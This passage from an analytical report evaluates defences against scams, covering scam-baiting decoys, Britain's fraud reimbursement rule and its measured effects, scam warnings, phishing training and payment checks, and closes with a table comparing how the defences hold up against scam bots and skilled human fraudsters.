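| The same decoys spread over eight times as many contacts | 16% → 39% | 1,077 → 3,934 | About seven times as high |

When conversations cost less, the scammer earns more from each one but also spends longer talking to decoys and so loses the accounts sooner, and these effects roughly cancel out. But a scammer who contacts many more people without meeting more decoys can steal far more before the accounts run out. Defenders would therefore have to add decoys as fast as scammers add contacts.

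In the simulation, scamming also becomes unprofitable when decoys make up about 55% to 60% of contacts. This threshold is probably much too low for real fraud. A victim's payment in the simulation is worth only 20 times the cost of one wasted turn in a conversation, and there are no ordinary people who would never pay. The simulation also assumes that scammers can't replace their mule accounts, but if they can recruit new ones cheaply, decoys only slow them down.

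Fraudsters may also learn to recognise decoys. In the simulation, 23% of decoys obtain details when scammers have no special skill at spotting them, but only 2% do when scammers spot them perfectly. More realistic decoys recover some of the loss. Some scammers had begun to recognise Daisy within two months. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) reports that, according to people who bait scammers as a hobby or a job, scammers quickly catch on to a predictable bot. A bank should therefore judge its decoys by how many mule accounts it closes before a victim pays into them, rather than by how many hours of scammers' time the decoys waste.

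### Reducing what a success brings in

Banks can stop a fraud at the last step by checking that an account belongs to the named payee, delaying suspicious payments or phoning the customer. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

Reimbursing victims doesn't take the money back from the fraudster. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned. The reimbursement rule reduces fraudsters' takings only if the prospect of paying makes firms block more fraud, which it seems to have done. One firm that had rarely reimbursed victims before said the rule was the main reason it invested in new controls,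 and its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. The results are less favourable when all the rule's costs and benefits are counted.

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months | +73 |
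| Assumed fall in scams that take longer to report | +18 |
| Rise in scams using international payments | −39 |
| Extra costs for payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| Total | −4 to +8 |

The rule doesn't cover international payments, and the total counts the whole rise in these scams as an effect of the rule, which may overstate the harm it did. Fraud might also have grown without the rule, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million of fraud.

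The rule applied to every firm at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Fraud rates fell by 52% to 94% at the five firms that had received the most fraud for their size, but by at most 23% at the five with the lowest rates. We would expect this pattern if the rule worked, since the worst firms had the most to lose. But unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance. The regulator could have separated the two explanations by introducing the rule at randomly chosen firms first.

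The banks' own figures seem to contradict the evaluation, but much of the difference comes from how the two date scams. Losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to Payment Expert (2026), and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that reimbursement helps victims but isn't stopping the fraud. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims can take 18 months on average to report investment scams, so many of those in the 2025 figures probably happened before the rule began. This delay also means it is too early to know whether the rule has reduced investment scams.

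Payment Expert also reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud, or 70p in every £1 attempted. That proportion is right only if the losses counted are the £703 million from unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards. Including the £576 million that victims transferred themselves lowers it to 57p. The 70p figure is therefore weak evidence of how well banks stop fraud that relies on persuasion.

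Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, about 30% less than the 2022 peak but 7.8% more than in 2024, according to Reverse Australia. Seers, a Reuters reporter, notes that only Britain requires reimbursement for this kind of fraud, so losses can fall substantially without such a requirement. Australian banks introduced name checks, decoys and closer cooperation at different times over these years, and the national totals don't show which measures helped.

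These measures delay ordinary customers' payments and subject them to awkward questions. Critics of reimbursement also worry that customers will become careless or make false claims. Frontier Economics found little sign of either, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of care and 0.5% for dishonesty, although some suspected more dishonesty than they could prove.

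The clearest sign of failure is money leaving by another route. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although they were already growing before the rule. Some fraudsters also seem to have asked for several small payments instead of one large one. A bank that counted only large domestic transfers would miss both changes. The regulator plans to hold a formal consultation on changes to the rules in December 2026 (PSR, 2026).

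### Warning, training and helping people

A warning works only if people notice it, believe it and act on it. Virgin Media O2 now flags more than 70 million suspected scam and spam calls a month before customers answer, according to ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 Harness AI to Flag 1 Billion Suspected SCAM* (2026). That figure shows how widely a phone company can apply a warning, but not how many people the warning protects. To find out, the company could leave the warning off for a small random group of customers and compare their scam losses with those of other customers, though it would have to justify withholding protection from the group.

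Too many warnings can also make people stop paying attention. Herley notes that computer users had already learned from false alarms to ignore security warnings. If a rising share of people dismiss a warning within a second or two, that would be an early sign.

The Commonwealth Bank found that 89% of Australians thought they could spot an AI deepfake scam, but only 42% were accurate in a test. It also found that 30% of scam victims had suspected something was wrong but went ahead anyway. General information about scams may not help someone who already has doubts but feels under pressure to pay. British payment firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to such customers directly, which they called "breaking the spell". These calls take time, so a bank has to reserve them for the riskiest payments.

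Training employees to recognise phishing is common, but the evidence for it is poor. According to SC Media, Mirian showed in 2025 that it "doesn't really work". Even effective training would give a company limited protection against an attacker who needs only one person to click. If 500 employees each have a 2% chance of clicking, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one will. Training that halves each person's chance lowers this only to 99.3%, though it would also halve the number of victims in a mass fraud that steals from each person separately. A company that must keep out every attacker therefore needs systems that stay secure after someone clicks.

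Software might give people a second opinion on suspicious messages. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) reports a test of four language models on 20 phishing emails and four genuine ones. Asking the models whether anything about an email was suspicious, rather than what its purpose was, more than doubled the chance of a correct detection. The paper reports no significant increase in false alarms, but four genuine emails are far too few to measure that. The models are also long out of date, so a bank or email provider would need to repeat the test with current ones.

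Helping past victims could prevent much more harm per person. Among the victims of one mail fraud that used Epsilon's lists, about 1 in 18 paid more than 20 times. If all the others paid once, those repeat victims made 55% of the payments. A bank that noticed the repetition after a few payments could phone the customer, offer to block similar payees and warn them about recovery scams. To check whether this worked, it could phone a random half of such customers first and compare how much the two halves lost over the next few months. Customers may find the calls intrusive. Fraudsters can also imitate them, so the bank should ask customers to ring back on a number they already have.

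### Which defences stop which attacks

| Defence | Against weak bots | Against skilled targeting | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on accounts and bulk messages | Strong | Weak | Scams move to another platform |
| Raids on compounds | Weak | Useful while humans do the work | Compounds reopen or bots replace staff |
| Current content filters | Useful against obvious scams | Weak | Operators switch to subtler messages or open models |
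| Decoys that waste time | Weak | Useful against human staff | Fraudsters recognise the decoys |
| Decoys that collect account details | Useful | Useful | Accounts close only after victims have paid |
| Payment checks and delays | Strong | Strong | Money leaves by another route |
| Staff training | Some effect | Weak | Test scores improve but losses don't |
| Help for past victims | Useful | Useful | The same people keep paying |

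These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested all the defences against both kinds of attack. Payment checks rate well against both because they work regardless of what the conversation cost or how convincing it was. Suppose banks stop half of all payments to fraudsters in the earlier example, where 1 person in 1,000 is viable in a population of 200 million. The human fraudster's victims fall from 72,000 to 23,000, and those of the equally persuasive bot from 197,000 to 96,000. The human's victims fall by well over half because some people are no longer worth pursuing at $20 a conversation. The bot still pursues nearly everyone, so its victims fall by only slightly more than half.

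Payment checks can't help when the victim gives away access instead of money. According to Binance, the hackers behind the October 2026 theft used a fake job interview to reach engineers' computers, then took the money themselves. A company can defend against such an attack by limiting what one employee's computer can reach and requiring several people to approve large transfers. These controls slow down legitimate work, but they don't rely on every employee recognising the deception.
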